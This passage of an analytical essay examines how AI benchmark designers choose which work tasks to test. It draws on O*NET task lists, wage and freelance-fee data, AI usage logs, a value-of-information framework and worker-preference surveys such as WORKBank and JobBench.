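A general list of work activities can help designers notice gaps in their own lists. In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) made one from O*NET's 18,796 task statements. They kept the 12,611 statements from occupations that need at least a medium amount of preparation, and removed 147 about mainly physical, performing or routine clerical work. A language model then rewrote about two-thirds of the remaining 12,464 to remove profession-specific vocabulary. Software grouped the rewritten statements into 108 clusters, which the researchers combined into 18 activities. They then sorted all 12,464 statements into these activities. The table shows seven of the activities.

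| Activity | Task statements | Share of all statements |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1,732 | 13.9% |
| Administration | 1,517 | 12.2% |
| Design | 992 | 8.0% |
| Coordination | 603 | 4.8% |
| Advising | 403 | 3.2% |
| Investigation | 377 | 3.0% |
| Emergency response | 212 | 1.7% |

These shares count statements, not hours or value, so they would be a poor basis for deciding what to measure. For example, coordination is only 4.8% of the statements, but the analysts in the APEX-Agents survey spent 28% of their time on meetings and communications. The two categories aren't the same, but part of the difference is probably that people coordinate while doing other tasks. A banker who builds a valuation model also chases colleagues for figures and warns the client about a delay, but a task list may record only the model.

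Tacit work, which people do without being able to explain it fully, is harder still to list. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before any reading changes, but the questionnaire lists only "monitoring patients". Even if nurses rate monitoring as very important and the designers write many test items for it, those items might not test that judgement. Watching nurses work and asking them why they acted when they did would uncover more of it.

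Emergencies are easier to name, but they take up so little time that a test blueprint based on hours may include no items on them. If a nurse spends two hours of a 2,000-hour year on cardiac arrests, cardiac arrests would get 0.1% of the test, which rounds to zero items out of 100. A larger survey wouldn't help, because the figure is correct. Designers could reserve a few items for rare, dangerous tasks and report the scores on them separately.

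AI also changes the work after a survey ends. In Lau and colleagues' value survey, 66% of bankers complained that AI output needed a lot of manual review. That review is a new task that a list written before AI tools were common would not include.

GDPval's figures give a rough idea of how large this task could become. Its public tasks take a professional 404 minutes on average, while reviewing an AI's attempt takes 109 minutes. Suppose a worker gives every task to an AI, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues use a success rate of 39% for GPT-5. Leaving out the few minutes that the model runs, the average time per task is

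109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 355 minutes.

Reviewing takes up 31% of that time. If the success rate rose to 80%, the total would fall to 190 minutes and reviewing would take up 57% of it. These figures come from graders who were new to each task, and workers would probably get faster with practice. Even so, a test based on a survey from before AI could have no items on reviewing, which might become the largest part of the job.

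Surveys can miss tasks that workers have handed over to AI. If bankers stop writing first drafts because AI does it for them, a new survey will show that they rarely write drafts. Evaluators still need to know whether the AI writes good ones. Researchers who repeat a survey should therefore ask which tasks get done, by a person or an AI, as well as which tasks respondents do themselves.

### From the survey to the benchmark

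Even when a task list is complete, designers drop some of the tasks when they turn it into test items. GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Suppose 60% of an occupation's work is digital, the minimum for GDPval to include the occupation. If a worker can do 70% of that digital work alone from supplied files, and 70% of the remaining work produces something a grader can mark, the benchmark can cover only about 29% of the occupation's work (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7).

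BankerToolBench uses only public information. Its market-data tool covers about 690 American listed companies, and no task contains confidential documents or data from a live deal. This makes the benchmark easy to share, but much of what bankers work with is confidential.

*JobBench* also filters tasks by what AI can already do. It runs several agents on each candidate task, several times each, and keeps the task only if the attempts together meet more than 90% of the marking criteria. A criterion counts if at least one attempt meets it. The filter guards against impossible criteria but, like xbench's feasibility filter, it also removes work that is too hard for current agents. A second professional could complete the task instead, which would show that it is possible and wouldn't exclude this work.

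Scoring can also leave out parts of the work that a task requires. Hua and colleagues compared what tasks require with what the scoring checks in three benchmarks. They examined one GDPval task, in which a model designs a tool for assessing the risks of giving federal grants to applicants. The instructions require the tool to work for every type of applicant. The public marking guide covers the tool's headings, length, topics and citations, but not whether it meets that requirement. This gap doesn't affect GDPval's main results, which come from expert comparisons.

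Their second example comes from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury bulletins. The model has to compare defence spending in 1940 and 1953 after adjusting for inflation, but the scoring checks only the final number. A model that reproduced the answer from its training data would get full marks, although the test is meant to measure reasoning from documents.

In their APEX-SWE audit, Hua and colleagues looked at software engineering more systematically and found that the tests for 13 of 25 tasks could miss data errors. For ten of the 13, the tests checked only some of the content that should match the source, and for the other three they checked none of it. Eleven of the 13 tasks produced collections of records, while ten of the 12 fully checked tasks produced a single record or value. In one task, the agent had to archive support tickets. Hua and colleagues wrote a script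 that passed all 14 tests even though it never contacted the ticket system and uploaded an empty table.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. For the task of uploading a table of users, Hua and colleagues wrote three scripts that uploaded wrong data, and all three passed. An extra check, which compared the uploaded rows with the original table, caught all three and still accepted the correct solution.

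### Can evaluators include physical work?

Surveys that leave out physical work miss large parts of jobs such as nursing. In 2022 the OECD ran two trials of another approach, described in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. It took 13 tasks from German and American tests that certify workers in six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. It asked 12 AI and robotics researchers how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that AI could do each task, rather than running the tests on robots.

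Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%. On each of nine tasks, at least seven of the 12 experts agreed about whether AI could do it, with a yes for four tasks and a no for five. The OECD calls this a full consensus, although a seven-to-five split would qualify. The experts also differed in general optimism, with averages across all the tasks from 30% to 73%.

The experts had trouble judging unfamiliar work. They didn't know whether to imagine a general-purpose robot or a machine built for one job, or whether to count the limits of today's robot hardware against the AI. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings. Experts gave an average of 35% to a briefly described manicure and 19% to a hair-waving task with detailed instructions. The manicure may be easier, but a short description can also leave out difficulties.

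In the second trial, the experts rated nine of the tasks on separate capabilities, such as dexterity and social reasoning. They found the categories vague and the three-level scale confusing, and many answered "don't know". The OECD decided to look for other uses for the occupational tasks.

The ratings predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to current AI. The certification tests are still a useful source of tasks because they cover physical work that computer-based benchmarks leave out. The experts liked seeing each task broken into steps. A designer could use those steps to test an AI directly on the language and reasoning parts of a nursing task, and ask experts to judge only the physical parts. The experts suggested that an AI specialist and someone who knows the occupation work together to redesign tasks for AI. Such pairs might also make better judges.

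### Is a narrow benchmark enough?

One reply to these omissions is that a benchmark doesn't have to represent a whole profession. Lau and colleagues focused on one kind of banking because they thought broader benchmarks oversimplified the work. If they claimed only that GPT-5.4 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 assignments written by bankers from leading firms, they would need sound scoring and enough items, but not a representative survey. A bank whose analysts do similar assignments could use that result no matter how Handshake had recruited its respondents.

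Hua and colleagues similarly distinguish an "evaluation gap", where the scoring misses something that the task or the benchmark's own claims require, from a "scope boundary", where real work would require something that the benchmark never claimed to test. In the GDPval example, a manager would in practice have to approve the grant tool, and someone would have to file it. OpenAI never claimed to test those steps, so the benchmark doesn't need to change as long as nobody treats a good score as proof that AI can run a grant review.

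This defence works only if the designers keep their claims narrow. But Lau and colleagues also say that their tasks "faithfully represent the distribution of actual junior-banker workflows". That broader claim depends on which bankers answered, which workflows were on the list and which of those the designers could turn into tests.

A narrow claim also doesn't establish what most deserves measuring, which the survey was meant to settle. Designers could address this by publishing the full list of surveyed tasks, with the hours reported for each and the reason for leaving any out of the benchmark. If the benchmark's tasks accounted for 40% of the reported hours, readers would know to treat AI's performance on the other 60% as unknown.

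## Do wages, prices and usage records give a better ranking?

Behavioural data, such as wages, fees and logs of AI use, record what people did or paid. They depend less than survey answers do on memory and on how people want their jobs to look. But each kind of record covers only part of the work, and some can't be broken down by task.

### Employment and wages

Government statistics show how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) uses these statistics to check whether benchmarks test the work that employs the most people or pays the most. It compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 test items in all, to 1,016 US occupations.

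OpenAI's GPT-5 matched each item to the O*NET job families and general work activities it involves, and an item could have several matches. To save money, Wang and colleagues drew items from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped once new batches added few new kinds of work. This left 10,288 items. Human annotators agreed with the model's matches about 90% of the time.

The test items are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which Wang and colleagues put at 7.6% of US employment. People in three other fields do most of their work on computers, but very few test items cover those fields.

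| Field | Share of tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark items |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Management also stands out when fields are ranked by total pay. Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers favour work that is easy to describe in words and easy to check. They acknowledge that better software skills can help AI in other fields too, which would justify some of the emphasis on computing.

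The item shares are only a rough measure of effort. WebShop, a test of online shopping, has 12,251 items but contributed only 300 to the sample, and a two-minute web search counts as much as a week-long project. Still, these flaws are unlikely to explain why only three items in every thousand are about law.

Payroll data can therefore help decide how much each occupation should count, a question that the surveys behind APEX and APEX-Agents left open. They are much less help in ranking activities within an occupation. To estimate how much employment depends on each of 41 work activities, Wang and colleagues had to multiply each occupation's employment by O*NET's importance ratings. Those ratings come from people, so this part of the ranking isn't based purely on behaviour.

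The results also depend on how finely O*NET divides work. Benchmarks concentrate on two activities, "getting information" and "working with computers", which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment on this measure. Neither share is low for a single activity, since an equal split across all 41 would give each 2.4%. It is more telling that benchmarks hardly test interaction with other people, which takes up much of the working week for the professionals in the APEX-Agents survey.

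Dividing an occupation's wages among its tasks by hours, as GDPval does, also assumes that every hour is worth the same. Suppose a lawyer who earns $80 an hour spends 1,500 hours a year advising clients and 500 hours filing documents. By this method, the advice is worth $120,000 and the filing $40,000, or 25% of the total. But if an assistant would do the filing for $20 an hour, the filing is worth only $10,000. The other $150,000 of the lawyer's pay must be for the advice, and filing's share falls to 6%. Wage statistics can't show how much of the pay is for each task, because employers pay for the whole job.

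### Fees for freelance jobs

Freelance work avoids this problem because clients pay for one job at a time. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, released in 2025, uses more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork for which clients paid over $1 million in total. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the jobs range from small bug fixes to new features worth up to $32,000. In some items, the AI writes code that must pass tests experienced engineers have checked three times. In others, it chooses among proposals for a job and must match the original manager's choice.

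Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding items and 44.9% of the management items, which would have earned it about $403,000. These scores are from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, bought old projects from freelancers for an average of $41 each. The benchmark's 240 projects include animations, building plans and video games, and each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The original work took an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633 per project, though the medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200.

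A fee is good evidence that someone wanted the work, but it is only a lower limit on what the work was worth to them. A client who would have paid $1,000 for a logo may get one for $200 because many designers compete for the job. Fees also depend on who does the work. The project averages imply a rate of about $22 an hour. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than an average project in the index. A ranking by price could therefore place a short legal memo above a 29-hour animation.

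The index also relies on self-reports, because the freelancers supplied both the hours and the fees. Brand and Burnham find it reassuring that the two correlate well, but the correlation is less reassuring than it looks. The same person reported both figures, and when a freelancer charges by the hour, fees automatically rise with hours.

Freelance markets leave out most of what employees do for their colleagues, such as training a junior or settling a disagreement between departments. The index leaves out even more. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that require physical labour, teamwork or contact with the client. They also removed work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and most legal work, because of concerns about personal data. The index includes projects in 23 categories. These lean towards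 visual and audio work because evaluators must view or listen to the results in a web browser.

Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing for a different reason. AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would do little to distinguish between models. Leaving them out makes sense for tracking progress, but the overall score therefore understates how much freelance work AI can do.

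In 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5 would be roughly 12% to 21%.

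Part of the increase comes from better testing conditions. Agents in the first round typically had an hour and a budget of at most $30 per project. The newer models had up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also had a second AI agent criticise their drafts.

Recording each project's fee lets evaluators weight the score by fee instead of counting every project equally. In 2025, this weighting changed the ranking of some models.

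| Model | Projects completed | Value of those projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |

GPT-5 completed about four projects and Grok 4 about five, but GPT-5 would have earned more. With so few projects, one expensive job could reverse their order by earnings. The table does show that Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but would have earned only 1.2% of the $143,991 available, because it succeeded mostly on low-paying projects.

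Cheap projects aren't always easier for AI, however. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that take people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human hours increased. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A designer can't assume that giving more weight to long or expensive work will lower scores.

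### Logs of AI use

AI companies can see which tasks people bring to their products. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by O*NET task, and OpenAI has published a similar study of ChatGPT messages. Because people choose to use these tools, usage records are evidence that they found AI worth trying for a task.

The ranking depends heavily on whose logs a designer uses, because a benchmark based on one company's logs would reflect its mix of customers. In the first edition of Anthropic's index, from early 2025, about 37% of Claude conversations involved computing tasks. OpenAI's study, published later that year, classed only about 4% of ChatGPT messages as computer programming. This is partly because the ChatGPT figure includes personal messages and uses a narrower category, but Claude was also especially popular with programmers.

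Logs also count only the work that people give to AI. Suppose lawyers spend 100 hours on first drafts and 400 hours on negotiation, and use AI for 80% of the drafting hours and 5% of the negotiation hours. The logs would cover 80 hours of drafting and 20 of negotiation, so drafting would seem four times as common as negotiation, even though lawyers spend only a quarter as much time on it. A benchmark weighted by these logs would mostly test what AI can already do, and would miss AI becoming good at negotiation.

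Miller and Tang's list of capabilities, which began with tasks that suited ChatGPT, has the same problem. The Remote Labor Index has the opposite bias because it leaves out writing that AI could already do. Neither is a representative sample of work, but logs are useful to a developer who wants to improve a product for its current users, and the index is better for noticing when AI starts to succeed at new kinds of work.

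The number of conversations doesn't measure value either. Someone may ask an AI ten questions about a formula and one about whether to sue a supplier. Logs also don't usually show whether the person used the answer.

### Firms' own records

Professionals who charge by the hour already keep the kind of records a designer would want. A law firm's bills can show who worked on a case, what they did and for how long. Firms rarely publish these bills because they contain confidential client information.

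Billing records cover only work that clients pay for. In the APEX-Agents survey, lawyers spent 27% of their time on administration, learning and non-productive activities, most of which clients would refuse to pay for. Lawyers also enter the hours themselves, sometimes days later, so some of the memory problems remain, and lawyers with targets for billed hours have a reason to round up.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where Brand and Burnham did their review, has built a benchmark from tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and the results are judged by the standards Epoch expects of people. When an Epoch researcher tried something similar earlier in the year, AI failed every task. By October, the best models,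 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

Those scores measure partial success. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer tests, including those of the two models in the title, met the standard for an employee.

This approach gives realistic tasks without asking anyone to rate them. But a list of regular tasks doesn't include the hours spent on each, so it can't show how much weight each task deserves, and the work of one research organisation may not resemble work elsewhere. Law and accounting firms could fill part of the gap by publishing the share of billed hours that goes to each type of task, without naming any client.

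### Tests generated from O*NET

Benchmark designers can also have an AI write tests from an official task list. *Self-building benchmarks* (Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) started with 2,058 core O*NET tasks from business and finance, computing, and management. This approach replaces the professionals who usually write test items, but it still relies on professionals to choose the tasks, because O*NET uses workers' ratings to decide which tasks are core.

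First, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and tools that a practical exam for each task would need. The researchers kept only the 149 tasks (7%) that a model could do remotely with just text and data, and no tools. A model then wrote each exam in six steps: an overview, instructions, test materials, the required answer format, an answer key and a program to score the answers. Automatic checks rejected exams that made no sense or whose answer key didn't get full marks. Claude's exams passed 83% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 78%, and those by OpenAI's o3 only 16%.

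The filter reverses the bias that Wang and colleagues found. Computing dominates existing benchmarks for agents, but here it has the smallest share of testable tasks, at 4%, compared with 10% for business and finance. Most computing tasks need software that these exams don't allow. A test's format can evidently cause it to overrepresent or underrepresent a field, regardless of the value of the work.

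Some results suggest that the exams don't represent the tasks very well. Models averaged 98% on "assist with annual budget development" but 13% on calculating an online merchant's revenue, sales and expenses. They also averaged 93% on keeping up with equal-opportunity law, although a single exam can test only what a model knows at the time. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler acknowledge that they haven't compared the models' scores with human workers' scores.

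Average scores rose from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to 66.5% for those released in 2025. This is partly because newer models follow formatting instructions better, since 49% of GPT-4o's submissions were invalid. The method's main advantage is that it costs little to repeat. A designer who has already weighted a blueprint in some other way could use the method to draft items for it, then pay professionals to check them.

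### Comparing the rankings for lawyers

Each source is incomplete, as legal work shows. In the APEX-Agents survey, lawyers spent about 12% of their time on research, more than on any other core activity. Within one occupation, ranking tasks by wages gives the same order as ranking them by hours. The Remote Labor Index can't be used to rank legal tasks because it excludes most of them.

The table uses invented figures for a law firm to show what would happen if all the other records existed. In a survey, lawyers report 700 hours a year on research, 500 on drafting, 300 on negotiation and 500 on administration. The firm bills clients for 500 hours of research, 600 of drafting and 400 of negotiation. It charges $300 an hour for research and drafting, which junior lawyers do, and $600 for negotiation, which partners do.

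| Task | Survey hours | Billed hours | Fees | AI conversations | Bills and survey combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 35% | 33% | 26% | 55% | 25% |
| Drafting | 25% | 40% | 32% | 35% | 30% |
| Negotiation | 15% | 27% | 42% | 4% | 20% |
| Administration | 25% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 25% |

Research ranks first in the survey and the AI logs, drafting in the bills, and negotiation in the fees. The survey and the bills are both meant to measure hours, so at least one of them must be wrong about whether research takes the most time. The fees measure what clients pay, so correcting errors in the data won't make their ranking match one based on hours.

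The last column takes the hours for research, drafting and negotiation from the bills and adds the survey's 500 hours of administration. This corrects the survey where a better record exists and adds the largest item missing from the bills. The administration figure still relies on the lawyers' memory, but the firm could check it against the total hours they work. If they worked 1,800 hours rather than 2,000, administration would take about 300 hours.

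A survey can also help explain usage records. The logs show little use of AI for negotiation, which might be because AI is bad at it, lawyers don't trust AI to do it, or the firm forbids it. Asking the lawyers would help distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the reason, a task that takes a fifth of the hours and appears in 4% of the AI conversations is a good candidate for testing, because the logs provide little evidence of how well AI does it.

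None of these records measures criticality directly. Checking for conflicts of interest might take a lawyer ten unbilled minutes per case, yet a mistake could force the firm to drop the client. Researchers can ask professionals about such harm in surveys, and could then check the answers against records of malpractice claims or medical errors. Those records would be incomplete too, since they leave out the mistakes that careful work prevented.

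All of this requires the survey and the records to divide work in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues couldn't use O*NET to classify freelance projects because many of its activities are too general, such as "Read materials to determine needed actions". They used Upwork's categories instead, which makes it hard to compare the project fees with O*NET's ratings. A designer who plans to check a survey against a firm's bills should therefore base the questionnaire on the firm's billing categories and add unbilled work.

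## Is economic value the right basis for choosing what to measure?

Evaluators can use bills, payroll data and time records to measure more accurately what each kind of work costs. But those records don't show whether the most expensive work is also the most worth testing, because that depends on what people will do with the results.

### When cost is a good guide to value

Dollar values based on hours and wages, such as GDPval's, measure what an employer pays to get a task done. An economist studying AI would rather know how much output would rise if AI made the task cheaper. A 1978 theorem by Charles Hulten links the two. In an efficient economy, a small improvement in productivity raises total output by roughly the size of the improvement times the share of spending on whatever improved. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of this theorem to estimate AI's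 effect on GDP from the fraction of tasks AI affects and the average saving on each.

Suppose a consultancy's report takes six hours to draft and four to check, and everyone earns the same wage, so drafting makes up 60% of the cost. If AI cuts drafting time by 10%, the theorem implies a saving of about 6%. This matches the actual saving, because the report takes 9.4 hours instead of ten.

Cost shares are a worse guide to large improvements than to small ones. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that the simple calculation ignores how easily one input can replace another and how producers depend on each other. If AI cuts drafting to 36 minutes, the report takes 4.6 hours, 87% of which is checking. A further 10% cut in drafting time would save only 1.3% of the total time, compared with 8.7% for the same cut in checking time. A benchmark based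 on the original hours would still give drafting 60% of its items.

A step that AI can't do may also hold up all the others. Suppose the consultancy's drafters have time for 120 reports a month, its checkers have time for 100, and the drafters aren't qualified to check. The firm can finish 100 reports a month. Halving the checking time would raise that to 120, while halving the drafting time would add no reports, although the firm might save money by employing fewer drafters. Yet drafting is one and a half times as valuable as checking if value is measured as time multiplied by wage.

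If the shortage of checkers lasted, the firm would probably hire more of them or pay them more, and cost shares would become a better guide again. Cost shares are therefore most misleading while work is changing quickly, which is when people most want to know what AI can do.

Economists include such bottlenecks in their models of AI and growth, but the models contain little detail about particular tasks. *GATE* (2025), for example, uses a single constant for how well AI and human labour substitute for each other, and acknowledges that the real patterns are probably much richer. A survey could help by asking workers which step they most often have to wait for.

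An essay on the forum LessWrong, *contra acemoglu on ai*, raises a different objection, that Acemoglu's calculation leaves out AI's effect on research. A scientist's wage doesn't include most of what other people gain from a discovery, so a benchmark weighted by pay would probably give research too few items. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), however, the economist Charles Jones argues that the research steps hardest to improve limit how much AI can speed up the production of ideas.

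### When a test could change a decision

Knowing a task's true value still wouldn't tell an evaluator whether to test it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it reduces expected losses if someone makes the best use of it. By this definition, a test has no value if no possible result would change what the decision-maker does.

Suppose a manager is deciding whether to delegate a task to an AI. Delegating gains *g* if the AI can do the task and loses *l* if it can't, and the manager thinks the probability that it can is *p*. Without a test, the manager should delegate if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*. A perfect test then saves the manager from an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*l*. If the manager would otherwise have kept the task, the test instead makes possible an expected gain of *pg*. In both cases, its value is the smaller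 of the two amounts:

value of a perfect test = min(*pg*, (1 − *p*)*l*)

The table applies this to three invented tasks. The last column is for a more realistic test, which gives the right answer 80% of the time.

| Task | Gain | Loss | Probability that AI can do it | Value of a perfect test | Value of an 80% accurate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable, and AI can almost certainly do it | 10 | 10 | 98% | 0.2 | 0 |
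| Less valuable, and nobody knows | 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Like the first, but failure is very costly | 10 | 200 | 98% | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The second task is less valuable than the first but much more worth testing, because the manager doesn't know whether to delegate it. The imperfect test is useless for the first task, because a failure would lower the probability that the AI could do the task only from 98% to about 92%, and the manager would still delegate it.

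Economic value still matters. If the first task's gain and loss were both 100, a perfect test of it would be worth 2, more than a perfect test of the second task. But a designer also needs to know how large the loss from a failure would be and how uncertain people are about the AI. Professionals' ratings of criticality can help estimate the loss. Forecasts from AI researchers are probably a better source for the uncertainty, and tasks on which they disagree are good candidates for testing.

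The probability in this example is the manager's uncertainty about whether the AI can do a kind of task, not the AI's error rate. If everyone already knows that an AI gets 98 out of 100 invoices right, they would learn nothing new from another invoice benchmark, though checking each invoice might still be worthwhile.

Calculations of AI's economic value can easily omit the cost of failure. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's work, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis. They estimate that trying GPT-5 once, then redoing the task if necessary, would save about $54 of the average $361 cost of a task, but their estimates of savings leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. GPT-5 failed to win about 61% of the time, so just under 2% of its outputs would be catastrophic. If reviewers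 missed all of these, an average loss of around $3,000 from each would cancel the savings.

A test result also has no value if nobody can act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that got new evaluation findings about its AI agents every two weeks but changed its production system only three times in five months. This suggests that the firm had enough information but too little capacity to make repairs, although bundling many changes into each release would produce the same pattern.

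### What workers want AI to do

Some researchers would choose tasks by what workers want to hand over to AI. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed American workers to build WORKBank, a database of these preferences. The survey drew on O*NET tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly. Respondents gave a short spoken interview about their work, then rated only the tasks they knew. Before rating each task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job. They then imagined an AI that could do the task completely and answered "how much do you want it to do it for you?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

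The final database covers 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Among people who gave a task at least 3, 69% said automating it would free up time for more valuable work, and 47% said the task was repetitive. In arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks averaged above 3.

| Among the most wanted | Rating | Among the least wanted | Rating |
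|---|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers: scheduling appointments | 5.00 | Ticket agents: tracing lost baggage | 1.50 |
| Payroll clerks: correcting past errors in pay | 4.60 | Editors: writing articles and other text | 1.60 |
| Statisticians: reporting results in graphs and tables | 4.50 | Accountants: preparing and checking accounts | 1.75 |
| Data entry keyers: keeping logs of completed work | 4.25 | Graphic designers: creating designs and layouts | 1.78 |

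Several of the tasks professionals least want AI to take over are central to their jobs, so a ranking by hours and wages would probably put those tasks near the top. Someone who became an editor because they wanted to write has good reason to keep doing the writing, however much it costs the employer.

The ratings of individual tasks are very imprecise, though. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for workers' characteristics and attitudes, only 5% of the remaining variance was between tasks. The rest was between people rating the same task. With roughly seven or eight ratings per task, the averages have a reliability of only about 0.3, by the formula used earlier for nurses' importance ratings, so a second survey could produce quite a different top 20. The between-task share rises to 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but Shao and colleagues chose those tasks because people agreed about them and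 rated them far from the overall average, which would raise the share in any case.

The broader results are more reliable because they pool many ratings. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or associated with losing their job, though both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22). Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how well current systems could do each task. The experts' ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with workers' wishes, so choosing tasks that current AI can do well is a poor way to find the ones workers want to hand over.

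Shao and colleagues then matched tasks to start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. They consider it a mismatch that 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers didn't much want automated. But those tasks made up 44% of the database, so start-ups were matched to them slightly less often than they would have been if workers' wishes made no difference.

### JobBench: a benchmark based on workers' wishes

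*JobBench*, released in May 2026, uses WORKBank to choose what to test. Its designers object to benchmarks that rank work by economic value because they think these treat AI as a substitute for workers. Yet economic value still influenced their choice of 35 occupations, since they took those with an average rating above 3 and ranked them by total wages. Within each occupation, they kept only duties that also rated above 3, then applied their practical filters. The result was 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set.

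The designers give two examples of how their tasks differ from GDPval's.

| Occupation | Task in GDPval | Task in JobBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Edit a story using a prepared packet of sources | Compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, identify communities at risk and assemble a set of articles |
| Technical sales representatives | Revise a quotation using price and freight information | Assemble a bid from the customer's request, a site survey, internal prices and a competitor's quotation |

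In the WORKBank survey, reporters said they wanted help with checking facts, and JobBench's example task involves more fact-checking than the other benchmark's. But two examples picked by the designers can't show how the benchmarks differ overall.

The lists of occupations differ too. JobBench includes data entry keyers, court clerks and petroleum engineers. It omits registered nurses, concierges, software developers, project management specialists, and financial and investment analysts, all of which are in GDPval. WORKBank's selection rules, rather than workers' wishes, probably explain most of these omissions. WORKBank leaves out occupations that don't mainly use computers, which would exclude nurses. It also requires O*NET's frequency ratings, which O*NET lacked for the last three occupations in that list when OpenAI built GDPval. A designer who wants to base a benchmark on workers' wishes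 would first have to survey workers in the missing occupations.

In JobBench's original tests, Claude Opus 4.7 came first on the harder set with 45.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% on that set, compared with 83.0% on GDPval. This gap doesn't mean AI is worse at the work people want to delegate. GDPval compares outputs with a human's, whereas JobBench checks a chain of linked criteria and gives no credit for the chain if the AI fails any of them. The harder set is also difficult by design, with features such as conflicting sources. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easy set, which covers the same occupations.

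JobBench aims to encourage AI that helps workers rather than replacing them, but choosing tasks that workers want to hand over doesn't guarantee this. WORKBank asks workers about AI that does a task completely, and JobBench tests whether an agent can finish the work on its own. A data entry keyer may want to hand over record-keeping but keep the job. If AI can do most of the keyer's tasks, the employer decides whether to keep the job. JobBench warns against using its scores to decide whether AI can replace workers.

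### Work that feels pointless

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people want to delegate tasks they find meaningless. The 202 American workers surveyed gave 620 ratings of 171 tasks. For each task, they said how far they agreed with five statements, such as that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it. The statements drew on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which the people who do them consider pointless. The workers also answered WORKBank's question about delegation.

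For each standard deviation more pointless a task felt, workers' desire to delegate it was 0.39 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). Workers also thought AI would need less help from them with tasks that felt more pointless. The same people answered all the questions, so a general dislike of a task could have influenced every answer, including how well they thought AI would manage alone.

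The tasks that felt most pointless included processing loan applications and preparing legal documents. People pay a good deal for this work, and mistakes can be expensive. One nurse found recording patients' vital signs less meaningful than ordering and interpreting tests, but the next nurse may depend on those records. Ghia and colleagues stress that a task can feel pointless and still serve an important purpose, such as holding someone accountable.

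A task can therefore be valuable even if workers want to delegate it. An employer deciding which AI tools to buy could look for tasks that are costly and that workers would be glad to give up. When the two criteria conflict, as they do over an editor's writing, a larger survey can't resolve the conflict, because workers and employers want different things.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Evaluators who worry about misuse want to know whether an AI could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. They choose these tests by the harm that could follow, and a survey of valuable work would be unlikely to suggest them. Making biological weapons, for example, is not part of any ordinary occupation, so the task has no wage and a frequency of zero.

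Asking about criticality, or how much harm mistakes in a task could cause, wouldn't help either, because building a weapon is harmful when it's done well. A benchmark could give great weight to dangerous mistakes by nurses and pharmacists and still have no items on misuse.

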